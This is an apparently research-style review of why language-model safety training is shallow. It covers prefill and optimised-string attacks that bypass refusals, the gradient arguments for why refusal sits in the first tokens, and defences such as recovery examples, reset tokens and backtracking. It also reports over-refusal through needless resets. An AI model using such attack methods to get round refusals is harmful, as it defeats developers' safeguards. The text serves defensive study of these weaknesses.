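Models newer than Llama 2 are also vulnerable to prefills, where someone else supplies the start of the model's reply. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that prefilling 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% in several model families, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% at 100 tokens. They counted a refusal only if one of a set of familiar phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed refusals that came later or used unusual wording. Outsiders can't repeat the test on Anthropic's newer models, which reject prefills. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models from six providers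 and found that all were vulnerable, though some newer reasoning models were less so.

Reasoning models complicate this account because their first tokens begin the reasoning, not the answer. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) studied smaller Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. The paper tracked how strongly each model's internal activations matched a pattern associated with refusing. The match fell sharply at the first token the model wrote, compared with ordinary chat models from the same families. Most replies began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they ended in a refusal.

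Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word cut harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion one. Openings of up to eight tokens were not reliably better than one. This resembles the apology test on base models, except that the opening steers a chain of reasoning. The newer Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to only 5.8% of the same requests without an added opening.

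*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a similar drop elsewhere, in the last few tokens of the reasoning just before the answer. The drop appeared in reasoning models that scored poorly on safety benchmarks, while Microsoft's Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3 showed little or none. The two papers use different methods to read the models' activations, which may explain some of the disagreement about where the drop occurs.

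Two recent training methods show that safety training can change more than the first few tokens. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding how to respond. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision and fades afterwards. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains safety through the model's reasoning, and its divergence from the base model stays high at later positions on safety prompts but very low on general ones. Where safety training changes a model therefore seems to depend on where the model decides what to do, which in an ordinary refusal is in the first few tokens.

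### Nearly impossible as a whole, nearly certain after one token

Two conditional probabilities show how a model can look safe without having learned to recover. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is

π(h | x) = π(first token of h | x) × π(rest of h | x, first token of h)

Qi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the first factor is 0 and the second is 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives the answer on its own, but it is certain to finish the answer if someone supplies one token.

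Suppose a base model starts to comply with harmful requests half the time and, once it has started, finishes the answer 90% of the time, so 45% of its replies are harmful. If training lowers the chance of starting to 0.01% but leaves the chance of finishing unchanged, fewer than one reply in 10,000 is harmful. However, anyone who supplies the opening of a compliant answer still gets a harmful reply 90% of the time.

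A safety score on complete replies depends only on the product of the two factors, so it doesn't favor lowering the first over the second. Any tendency to lower one rather than the other must come from how training works.

### How harm information concentrates at the start

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. The title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a scoring model trained on people's preferences grades complete replies. Young considers training that minimises

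λ × (expected harm) + (KL divergence from the base model)

where harm is a score from 0 to 1 for the whole reply, and λ sets how much harm counts against staying close to the base model.

The analysis tracks h_t, the expected harm of a reply given its first t tokens, if the model writes the rest. Each new token can raise or lower h_t, but the average change is zero because h_t already averages over everything the model might write next. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. h_t starts at the model's average harm and ends at the actual harm of the finished reply.

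A reply with only two decisions makes this concrete. The model opens with compliance 70% of the time and with a refusal otherwise. After a compliant opening it turns back with probability 0.01. Harm is 1 if it complies and doesn't turn back, and 0 in all other cases. Before the reply starts,

h_0 = 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693

The probability of a harmful response starts at 0.693. It falls to 0 if the model refuses and rises to 0.99 if the model begins to comply. Weighted by the probabilities of these two openings, the values average 0.693. After a compliant opening, the next decision moves the probability from 0.99 to either 0 or 1, and almost always to 1.

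Young calls the average squared change in h_t at a position its harm information. Summed over all positions, harm information equals the variance of harm. In the example, the total is 0.213, and the opening contributes 0.206, or 97%. The later positions, where the model could turn back, therefore add little information about harm.

The training signal follows the same pattern. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm is a sum with one term per position:

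gradient at position t = average over prefixes of Cov( h_t, ∇ log π(token t | prefix) )

The second quantity in the covariance is the change in the weights that would make the chosen token more probable. A position therefore receives a signal only if making its more harmful tokens more probable takes different weight changes than making its less harmful ones more probable. Changes in expected harm at other positions don't affect the signal at position t, because earlier changes are already fixed when the model picks token t, and later ones average to zero whichever token it picks.

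For a choice between two options, with its own adjustable log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), the size of this term is

(probability of reaching the choice) × p(1 − p) × (difference in expected harm between the options)

This gives 1 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.208 at the opening and 0.7 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 1 = 0.007 at the point where the model could turn back. Training therefore pushes the model thirty times as strongly towards refusing at the start as towards recovering.

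In some replies, the first k tokens completely determine the harm score. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon. After that point, no available token changes h_t, so the covariance and the gradient are exactly zero. Only the KL penalty still acts there, and it holds the model to its base behaviour. Young also shows that if λ is small, the divergence at each position is at most proportional to λ² times the harm information. This would explain the curve that Qi and colleagues measured, and it fits *ShallowDefend*, where the divergence peaks near the decision and then fades.

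### Unsampled states and fixed outcomes

In the formula for a two-way choice, the signal can vanish for two reasons. The first factor is tiny if the model almost never reaches the state, and the last factor is zero if nothing the model writes after reaching it can change the outcome.

When a model refuses from its first word, reinforcement learning runs into a familiar problem: the model rarely reaches the states it needs to learn to recover from. In the two-decision example, the training signal for turning back after a compliant opening shrinks 700-fold as such openings fall from 70% of replies to 0.1%.

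How much recovery the model learns before compliant openings become rare depends on how often it recovers at the start. Suppose the decision to open with compliance and the decision to turn back afterward have separate log-odds, there is no KL penalty, and training follows the gradient in small steps until one reply in 1,000 is harmful. A model that initially turns back 1% of the time ends at 1.1%, while one that starts at 20% ends at about 91%. Ordinary training can therefore teach recovery if the model already recovers fairly often while compliant openings are still common. If it almost never recovers, those openings become rare before it learns much from them.

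Fixed outcomes are a separate problem that more sampling doesn't solve. After a disclosure that no refusal can take back, an apology won't improve the harm score, however many times a developer puts the model in that state.

Young's strict result covers only this second problem. After an opening such as "Step 1:" the model can still refuse, so the harm is not yet fixed and the state lies within the horizon. Young's own formula for the ideal policy there multiplies the base model's probability for each token by

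exp( −λ × expected harm after that token )

In the two-decision example, turning back leads to harm 0 and continuing leads to harm 1, so the log-odds of turning back rise by λ. If λ is 5, recovery goes from 1% to about 60% with no special penalty. The ordinary objective rewards recovery in such states, so a model that doesn't recover there hasn't reached the optimum. Young's claim that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation, is therefore too broad. It holds once the outcome is fixed, but before that point the main obstacle is that the model rarely visits the state.

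The two problems need different remedies. A developer can give the model experience of a state it would not sample by supplying a harmful prefix. If the outcome is already fixed in that state, the developer also has to change what training rewards or show the model a correction to imitate.

### When every position shares the same weights

Young's main result on the divergence also assumes that each position has its own parameters. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training it to open with a refusal also changes its later predictions. Young covers this case in an appendix. Predictions past the harm horizon may then differ from the base model's, but the differences are unrelated to harm. Young predicts that a model trained in the ordinary way will diverge somewhat from its base model late in a harmful answer but still recover about as rarely.

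The proof again covers only positions where the harm is already fixed, and no change there could be connected with harm. It doesn't rule out that shared weights carry some refusal behaviour into states where the model can still turn back. The prediction gives a good reason not to treat divergence as a measure of recovery. The high divergence at late positions in *SAVeR$^2$* shows that training changed the model's text there. Showing that the model recovers at those positions would require starting it from harmful prefixes of different lengths and counting how often it turns back.

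Zhang, Estornell and their co-authors provide some of the best evidence on how far refusal behaviour carries over to later parts of an answer. They inserted the marker that normally opens a model's turn in a chat into the middle of a harmful answer. Many models then refused, and Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate went back above 95% even after 500 harmful tokens. They also trained a linear classifier on the models' internal activations at the inserted marker, and it distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. The same kind of classifier was consistently less accurate at the last ordinary token of the answer.

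These models can therefore still detect harmful text and refuse hundreds of tokens into a reply. But ordinary training has tied refusal to the start of a turn, and using the same weights at every position has not been enough to extend it to the middle of an answer. It is encouraging for recovery training that the models already have much of what they need.

### Penalising the failure to recover

For states where ordinary training gives no signal, Young adds a third term to the objective. It takes harmful prefixes from outside the model and charges a penalty according to how unlikely the model is to write a recovery token next, meaning a token such as "Sorry" that suggests it is turning back:

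μ × Σ γ^(t−1) × (1 − probability of a recovery token at position t)

The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty. The discount γ is at most 1, and a smaller value weakens the penalty further into the reply. Past the harm horizon, the best trade-off between this penalty and the KL term has a simple form:

new log-odds of recovery = base log-odds of recovery + μγ^(t−1)

Suppose the base model recovers with probability 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Raising the log-odds by 3 multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, and gives a probability of about 17%. Raising them by 5 multiplies the odds by about 148 and gives about 60%. The KL divergence from the base model at that position is 0.33 for the smaller shift and 2.1 for the larger one.

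With μ = 5 and γ = 0.99, the shift at the hundredth token is about 1.8, and recovery there is 6% instead of 60%. Setting γ to 1 keeps the shift the same at every depth, but the total divergence grows without limit as replies get longer. Young sees this as a trade-off between how deep the safety goes and how much general ability the model keeps.

A model that almost never recovers is much harder to change. If its probability of recovering is one in a million, raising the log-odds by 5 increases that probability only to about 0.015%, and reaching 50% takes an increase of about 13.8. Long harmful prefixes may well make recovery that unlikely.

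These figures also assume that the penalty and the KL term give each prefix the same weight. In the full objective, the penalty averages over the supplied prefixes, and the KL term averages over text the model writes itself. Young notes that the shift must therefore be multiplied by the ratio of the prefix's frequencies in the two sets. If a prefix is 100 times as common among the supplied prefixes as in the model's own text, a shift of 3 becomes 300, and the KL term does almost nothing to keep the model near its base behaviour there. The percentages only illustrate the mechanism, and Young's paper contains no experiments that could support a forecast for a real model.

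Treating recovery as a single token is the weakest part of the proposal. Young's examples of recovery tokens include "I", which begins both "I can't help with this" and "I would start with the back door". A model could lower its penalty by writing "I" more often without refusing more often. It could also write "Sorry" and then give the harmful answer. Some good corrections contain no apology, such as a sentence that turns a dangerous instruction into a warning. Wang and colleagues found that making common refusal words more likely makes replies safer, so these tokens are clearly somewhat informative, but a developer would still have to judge the whole continuation. Young also concedes that refusing in the middle of a reply may sometimes be worse than finishing it with proper context.

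### When the rest of a refusal is already predictable

Supervised fine-tuning is shallow too, but it doesn't use harm scores, so they can't be the reason. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue in whatever direction its text has already taken. After "I cannot fulfill", a base model already predicts much of the refusal. Fine-tuning raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets 99 times the increase of one with a probability of 0.99. The unlikely tokens are at the start of the refusal, so most of the learning happens there.

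Lyu and colleagues prove this for both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. They assume that after some position the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of the model's predictions at later positions is then at most a constant times √(2ε), and those predictions stay close to the base model's throughout training. If ε is 0.01, √(2ε) is about 0.14.

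Real models are much less certain than the bound assumes. On 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, the average probability that base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the next token rose steeply over the first few positions and then settled around 0.5. When ε is 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound no longer implies any reduction. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements support only a weaker version of their assumption.

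The softer version is still plausible, because the average training update depends on how well the base model's probabilities match the training data. If a refusal continues with "request" half the time and the model already gives that word a probability of 0.5, half the examples push the probability up and the other half push it down. The pushes cancel on average, even though the model was uncertain about the next word. The apology test suggests that base models' probabilities match the training data fairly well once a refusal has begun.

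Supervised safety training mostly changes the first few tokens partly because the rest of a refusal is predictable, and partly because ordinary refusal datasets contain no states in the middle of a harmful answer. Even if the later tokens of a refusal taught the model a lot, they would teach it to continue refusing, which it already does well. Preference optimisation can train the model on harmful prefixes, because the worse reply in a pair may be a harmful answer. But the model only learns to make the next harmful token less likely, and gets no example of a good correction.

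In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary refusals mixed with harmless instructions. The model still gave harmful answers in 75.3% of cases after 25 supplied tokens and in 84.3% after 100. The additional refusals did not teach it to recover, which is what we would expect given that such training data lacks unsafe states and its refusals are predictable.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the learning signal weakens at later token positions. It gives two reasons: later tokens depend on longer chains of computation, and early tokens affect every later prediction, so they receive gradient from many parts of the loss. On Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports a divergence from the base model of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones. All of the explanations predict this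 decline, so the measurement can't distinguish between them. The argument about early tokens is also incomplete, because a transformer has no separate weights for early positions that could receive the extra gradient.

Bach and colleagues look for incomplete learning by counting base-favoured tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. After harmful prefixes, they found 45 of these at the first few positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The count is a doubtful sign of incomplete learning. Any two different distributions must have such tokens, because the probabilities in each add up to 1, and the count was highest where training had changed the model most. The base model was also from Llama 3.1 and the chat model from Llama 3, so some of the difference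 between them may be unrelated to safety.

A more informative experiment lowered the scores of tokens the base model favoured at each step of generation, which exaggerated whatever difference training had made. When the attack supplied the first four tokens of the answer, this intervention cut its success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points. This suggests that the small changes ordinary training makes at that depth favour safe answers. But it is little evidence of how a model would behave when it is already a hundred tokens into a harmful answer.

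Lyu and colleagues also found that harmful text placed late in a refusal can redirect a model into a harmful answer, so extending protection further into the reply is not enough by itself. A state's position in the reply is a poor indicator of whether it is dangerous. The model needs practice at turning back from harmful text wherever it appears.

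## Supervised examples that turn from harmful text to a refusal

The most direct way to give a model practice at turning back is to write out examples of it and fine-tune on them. Qi and colleagues call theirs safety recovery examples, and most later supervised methods change only a step or two of their procedure:

1. They collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from red-teaming data (prompts that people wrote to provoke a model into misbehaving), and made sure that none appeared in their tests.
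2. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote a refusal of each request, and a copy without its safety training wrote a harmful answer. This gave 256 triplets of request, harmful answer and refusal.
3. Whenever training uses a triplet, a random draw sets k, the number of harmful tokens to keep. Half the time k is 0 and the example is an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100.
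4. The model reads the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and training makes the refusal more probable as the continuation.
5. Each batch combines 16 of these examples with 64 ordinary requests, for which the target is the reply the original model gave.

The quantity to minimise is

0.2 × average of −log π(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens) + 0.8 × average of −log π(original reply | ordinary request)

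The second term preserves the model's everyday behaviour. Training went through the triplets ten times, so the model saw each harmful answer cut at about five different points. In total, it saw roughly 1,280 recovery examples over 160 updates, which is very little training. Qi and colleagues had to start from the finished chat model because Meta has not published its safety data. They expect the examples would work better if used throughout safety training.

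| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 harmful tokens supplied | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 harmful tokens supplied | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised strings, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised strings, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
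| Unusual sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Most of the reported figures come from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and the other two sets are similar. Retraining made the model slightly less helpful. Judges preferred the retrained model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining.

The first four tests closely resemble the training data. A different model, a copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, wrote the test prefixes, but they are still plain harmful answers that directly follow a harmful request. All four prefix lengths also fall within the range used in training. In the other four tests, the model writes its own opening. Attacks succeeded less often there too, though optimised strings still worked nearly one time in five. These tests are demanding because the figures for optimised strings average the three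 most successful of ten attempts, and the sampling test counts the worst reply from many settings.

It is less clear that better recovery explains the second group of results. Half the examples were ordinary refusals, which could have made the model less likely to start a harmful answer without making it better at recovering from one. Those refusals don't explain the results for supplied prefixes, though. When Lyu and colleagues tried extra refusals alone, the same model still gave harmful answers in at least 75% of cases.

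Recovery examples gave only partial protection against later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the retrained model gave harmful answers in 2.1% of cases, compared with 23.4% for the original. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 55.2% and 88.9%.

### Starting again with a reset token

A model trained this way leaves the harmful opening in its reply. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the model a special reset token. When the model produces this token, the software returns only the part of the reply that follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context, so the model can take account of what went wrong as it writes the new reply.

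They took their examples from an existing preference dataset, keeping 1,367 pairs in which a classifier judged the preferred reply safe and the other unsafe. They then drew random prefixes of each unsafe reply until the classifier labelled one unsafe, and cut the reply there. In the supervised version, the model reads the request and this prefix, and is trained to output the reset token followed by the safe reply.

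The preference version uses two kinds of pair:

- The unsafe prefix, a reset and the safe reply rank above the complete unsafe reply.
- The complete safe reply ranks above a prefix of itself followed by a reset and the unsafe reply.

Both replies in each pair begin with the same prefix, so its probability cancels out when direct preference optimisation compares them. Training therefore compares resetting with carrying on, and doesn't reward the model for writing the harmful prefix.

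Supervised training alone lowered Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers only from 5.3% to 4.8%, and the model reset on just 0.2% of the test prompts. With preference training added, it reset on 49.9% of the prompts and gave unsafe answers to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model that had the same two stages without resets. For Gemma-2-2B, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. One likely reason for the weak supervised result is that the reset token is new and starts with almost no probability, whereas Llama-2-7B-Chat could already refuse.

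| Attack | Llama-3-8B without resets | With resets | Gemma-2-2B without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| Optimised strings | 62.5% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
| Automatically rewritten jailbreak prompts | 84.0% | 37.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |
| Strings optimised to prevent a reset | 73.0% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 27.5% |

As in Qi and colleagues' results, the gain was largest for supplied openings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rewritten prompts may have worked best because they are long and unlike anything in the training data. Repeated attempts also remained a problem, since the Llama model with resets gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of prompts when randomly sampled ten times per prompt, compared with 66% without resets.

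### If the user has already read the text

Many chat products display a reply while the model is writing it. If the user has already read the harmful part, a reset only clears it from the screen and prevents the rest from appearing. To keep the user from reading the harmful part at all, the software has to hold text back until the model has had a chance to reset.

Resetting the whole reply can also be wasteful. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pages of good code that contain one offensive comment. Its model marks the bad passage and writes a replacement. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), simplifies this to a command to delete the last X tokens. The software deletes them from a small buffer of text that the user hasn't seen yet.

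The buffer works only if it is longer than the passage to be deleted. Timings from Sel and colleagues imply that hosted models write about 20 to 30 tokens a second, so a 100-token buffer would delay the start of a reply by three to five seconds. Zhang and colleagues measured an average extra wait of one second on their safety prompts. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of that delay with little loss of safety.

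Both methods also require that users can't interfere with the special tokens. A person who runs downloaded weights can block them or read the discarded text. When Sel and colleagues blocked the deletion command in their final model, the share of harmful replies rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the 24% for a model with no such training. Most of the protection therefore depends on a company running the model on its own servers.

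### Keeping the harmful text out of the loss

The harmful prefix has to be in the model's context, but the loss should be computed only on the correction. Developers call this masking. Without it, each recovery example would also teach the model to begin a harmful answer. A few such updates can undo a model's refusals, so training without masking could easily reduce safety more than the corrections improve it.

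BSAFE is a partial exception. Its model must copy the toxic passage between two markers before replacing it, so the training target includes toxic text. Because the copying always follows a marker, it need not make the model more likely to write such text unprompted. Copying is slow, though, and the later deletion command saves about 70 tokens per correction.

Preference training can fail in another way. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, point out that direct preference optimisation multiplies each update by

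h^β / (s^β + h^β)

where s and h are the current probabilities of the safe and harmful replies, each divided by its probability before training, and β is a constant. At the start this weight is ½. Suppose β is 0.5 and training has made the harmful reply a million times less likely without changing the safe one. The weight is then about 0.001, and learning has nearly stopped even though the refusal is no more probable than before. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the refusal directly after harmful prefixes and use a separate term to make the harmful answer less likely. The high reset rates in Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that preference training can still teach recovery if the pairs isolate the moment of turning back.

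### Where to cut and how to join

The cut points determine which states the model is trained to recover from. If the cut comes too early, the prefix may be only "Sure, here is", and the only sign of harm is in the request. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by requiring a prefix that the classifier already labels unsafe. But a classifier that flags harm late would leave the model without training in the early states where turning back prevents the most harm. Cutting at random across a whole answer also produces few early examples, since only a fifth of the cuts in a 500-token answer would fall within the first 100 tokens.

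Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, avoid this by training at every position. One part of their loss resembles that of Qi and colleagues, with the harmful answer cut off at any point. The other part sums −log π("sorry") over all positions in the harmful answer, so a 300-token answer trains the model to switch to a refusal at 300 positions instead of one. They tested Llama-3-70B with harmful requests presented as text to complete, outside the usual chat format. The attack success rate was 4.0% with their method and 25.0% with recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues.

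The method also helped a model that already had extensive safety training. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 34.9% to 2.2%. The model's score fell from 97.8 to 94.3 on a general helpfulness test and from 91.6 to 89.0 on school mathematics. Training a model to produce a single word at every position has the same weakness as Young's proposed penalty, because the model can write "sorry" and then continue the harmful text.

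Joining the harmful text and the refusal abruptly is easy and lets the developer cut off the harmful text at any point, but the model may learn to react to the join itself. A more natural transition would finish the thought and then turn to the refusal, perhaps with "However". Zhao and colleagues give extra weight to such words, which they find by looking for tokens that a safety-trained model makes much more probable. A reset avoids the stylistic problem because the user never sees the join, but the model still has to recognise when to reset.

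Sel and colleagues' 2026 method starts with a good answer from the model being trained and inserts a harmful passage where it fits the context. The researchers therefore know exactly how much to delete, and the text after the deletion is in the model's own style. This greatly improved the quality of chat replies. In a head-to-head comparison with an ordinary instruction-tuned model, a model trained on the original BSAFE data won 28.2% of the time, while one trained on the new data won 49.4%.

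### How much ordinary data to include

| Method | Harmful text in the example | Target | Ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | None half the time, otherwise the first 1 to 100 tokens | Refusal | 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | A prefix that a classifier labels unsafe | Reset, then a safe reply | 90% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Any length up to the whole answer | Refusal, plus "sorry" at every position | 95% |
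| Lyu and colleagues | 50 tokens inserted into a refusal | The refusal again, from its beginning | 50% |

With too little ordinary data, the model becomes less useful and may start to refuse harmless requests. In early experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained on equal amounts of safety and ordinary data, which made the model much less helpful without making it meaningfully safer. The right share of ordinary data probably depends on the starting model, since they trained base models that still had to learn to be assistants.

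The ordinary training data also needs replies that discuss something dangerous for a good reason and rightly continue. Every harmless reply teaches the model to carry on at each token, but few of the replies in a general dataset sound dangerous. A model could learn to turn back whenever a reply mentions a weapon or a drug and still score well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Zhao and colleagues therefore also test on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

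The Llama model often used the reset token needlessly, resetting on half of the safety prompts although the version without resets gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of them. Outside the safety tests, Zhang and colleagues' models almost never reset. The preference pairs may be partly responsible for the needless resets. In the pairs meant to discourage them, the text after the reset is always unsafe, so the model can learn to avoid the unsafe text and still reset too readily. Zhang and colleagues mention using a needless reset followed by another safe reply instead, but did not try it.

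### Training on the worst case

All these methods except the two by Sel and colleagues put the harmful text at the start of the reply. To train a model to resume a refusal that harmful text has interrupted, Lyu and colleagues take the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and insert them after 32 randomly chosen points in a refusal, which gives 32 possible prefixes. The current model then scores each one:

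score = average log-probability of the next harmful tokens − average log-probability of the likeliest refusal opening

There are four stock refusal openings to choose from. Training uses only the available prefix with the highest score, where the model is most inclined to continue the harmful answer. The text still comes from outside the model, but the selected prefix changes as the model learns.

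The table compares this with a version of Qi and colleagues' method that always supplies 50 harmful tokens at the start. Each cell gives two attack success rates, the first with 25 harmful tokens and the second with 100.

| Model | Training | Harmful text inserted into a refusal | Harmful text at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | At the start | 18.4%, 34.3% | 3.8%, 20.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Worst case | 2.7%, 5.9% | 6.5%, 21.2% |
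| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | At the start | 18.3%, 35.3% | 1.3%, 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Worst case | 1.9%, 10.4% | 1.6%, 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | At the start | 13.2%, 24.8% | 7.1%, 22.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Worst case | 0.3%, 6.6% | 13.8%, 29.2% |

Worst-case training clearly helps when the harmful text comes partway through a refusal, as it does in its own training examples. When the harmful text comes at the start, this training makes little difference on Llama 2 and does worse on Gemma at every length tested. Mixing the two kinds of example would be a sensible next step. Length also matters, since Llama 3.1 trained with harmful text at the start had a failure rate of 4.2% at 50 supplied tokens, the length used in training, and 20.6% at 75. This suggests that developers should vary widely where they cut off the harmful text, and test with longer text than any used in training.

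The comparison changes both the position of the harmful text and the selection of the worst case, so it doesn't show whether the selection is worth its extra computation. The scoring is also crude, because it counts an attack as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appears in the next 50 tokens. This favours a model that has just been trained to produce those phrases. On a separate benchmark, worst-case training cut the success rate of optimised strings against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.5% to 2.5%, but the only baseline was the original model.

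Instead of a written correction, Bach and colleagues use an exaggerated version of the chat model's own predictions as the target at each position in a harmful answer. Each token's target score is 1.2 times the chat model's score minus 0.2 times the base model's. They also penalise the tokens the base model favours. They report that attack success fell by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models. The method relies on the chat model already leaning towards safety at that point in the answer, so it may have little to amplify where that tendency is missing.

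### Supplied passages and the model's own

Sel and colleagues (2026) tested supervised examples on harmful text that someone else supplied and on replies that the model wrote entirely itself. They trained five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, all released in 2024, on 300,000 examples with inserted harmful passages. They then trained some copies further with reinforcement learning, in which a critic model judged the copies' replies.

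| Training | Harmful text supplied partway through | Model writes the whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Supervised backtracking | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| Supervised backtracking, then reinforcement learning | 3–7% | 1–2% |

The supervised examples cut attack success by more than 90% when the harmful text was supplied, but by only about 40% when the model wrote everything itself. Reinforcement learning without a reward for backtracking hardly helped in the second case, leaving the attack success rate at 22% to 25%. Combining the supervised examples with reinforcement learning worked far better, and it let the model practice on violations from its own replies, which the inserted passages could not provide.

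## Reinforcement learning that starts from another model's unsafe reasoning

Autoregressive consistency also affects reasoning models, even when they continue reasoning that another model wrote. Peng and colleagues measured this on five models of different sizes that DeepSeek trained on the output of R1. The smallest gave safe answers to 14% of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, and the largest to 72%. When the four larger models continued from the first 200 words of the smallest model's reasoning, their safety scores fell by 36.4% on average. When the four smaller models continued from the largest model's reasoning, their scores rose by 91.7%.

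Both figures are averages of relative changes, which makes the rise look much bigger than the fall. The smallest model's score rose from 14 to 51, which accounts for most of the 91.7%. In percentage points, the fall (21) and the rise (20) are about equal.

Whether a prefix helps depends on which model continues from it. Qwen3-4B, a newer model from another family, scored 95% on its own, 77% when continuing from the smallest model's reasoning, and 84% when continuing from the largest model's, which was less safe than what Qwen3-4B would have written. Similarly, in mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on a standard set of problems fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it had to continue from the smallest model's work, although it could solve many of those problems from scratch.

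Models often follow bad reasoning that they could have recognised as bad. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek's distilled models whether pieces of reasoning were useful for a given problem (*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*). Most models correctly rejected passages that were empty rambling or addressed a different question. But when the same passages appeared in the models' own reasoning, every kind lowered performance, and larger models coped worse than smaller ones with short irrelevant passages. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably with incorrect reasoning, but the models still did much worse than when they started from scratch. They lacked the habit of acting on the flaws they could detect, and a developer can try to train that habit.

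### How RECAP works

RECAP supplies reasoning that leans the wrong way for the request and rewards the model for reaching a good answer anyway. The procedure is as follows:

1. A weakly safety-trained reasoning model, DSQwen-7B, writes five pieces of reasoning for each harmful request. The researchers keep one that a classifier labels unsafe. If there is none, they keep the one that the classifier considers least likely to be safe. They cut it to its first 500 words.
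2. A copy of DSQwen-7B, fine-tuned only on safety data until it refuses too much, writes over-cautious reasoning for harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.
3. Half of these harmful and harmless requests receive their prefix. The other half start from nothing, as do all the mathematics problems in the training set.
4. The model being trained writes 16 continuations for each request, finishing the reasoning and then answering.
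5. Other models grade the final answer for safety if the request was harmful and for helpfulness if it was harmless. Mathematics answers earn a reward if they are correct.
6. Training masks the supplied tokens and adjusts the probabilities of those the model wrote.

Because the prefixes include over-cautious reasoning as well as unsafe reasoning, the model has to reassess the request. If every prefix were unsafe, it could earn its reward by turning towards refusal whenever it was given a prefix.

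The training set contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones and 3,000 mathematics problems. In one pass through it, the model saw about 500 unsafe prefixes and made 8,000 attempts to recover from them. Supervised methods instead give the model one written refusal to copy for each prefix.

### The training objective

Peng and colleagues use DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced for mathematics. It scores each reply against the others in its group:

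A = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A is called the advantage. If 4 of 16 continuations earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, so each recovery counts for more when recoveries are rare.

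Training then maximises

(1/N) × Σ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) × A )

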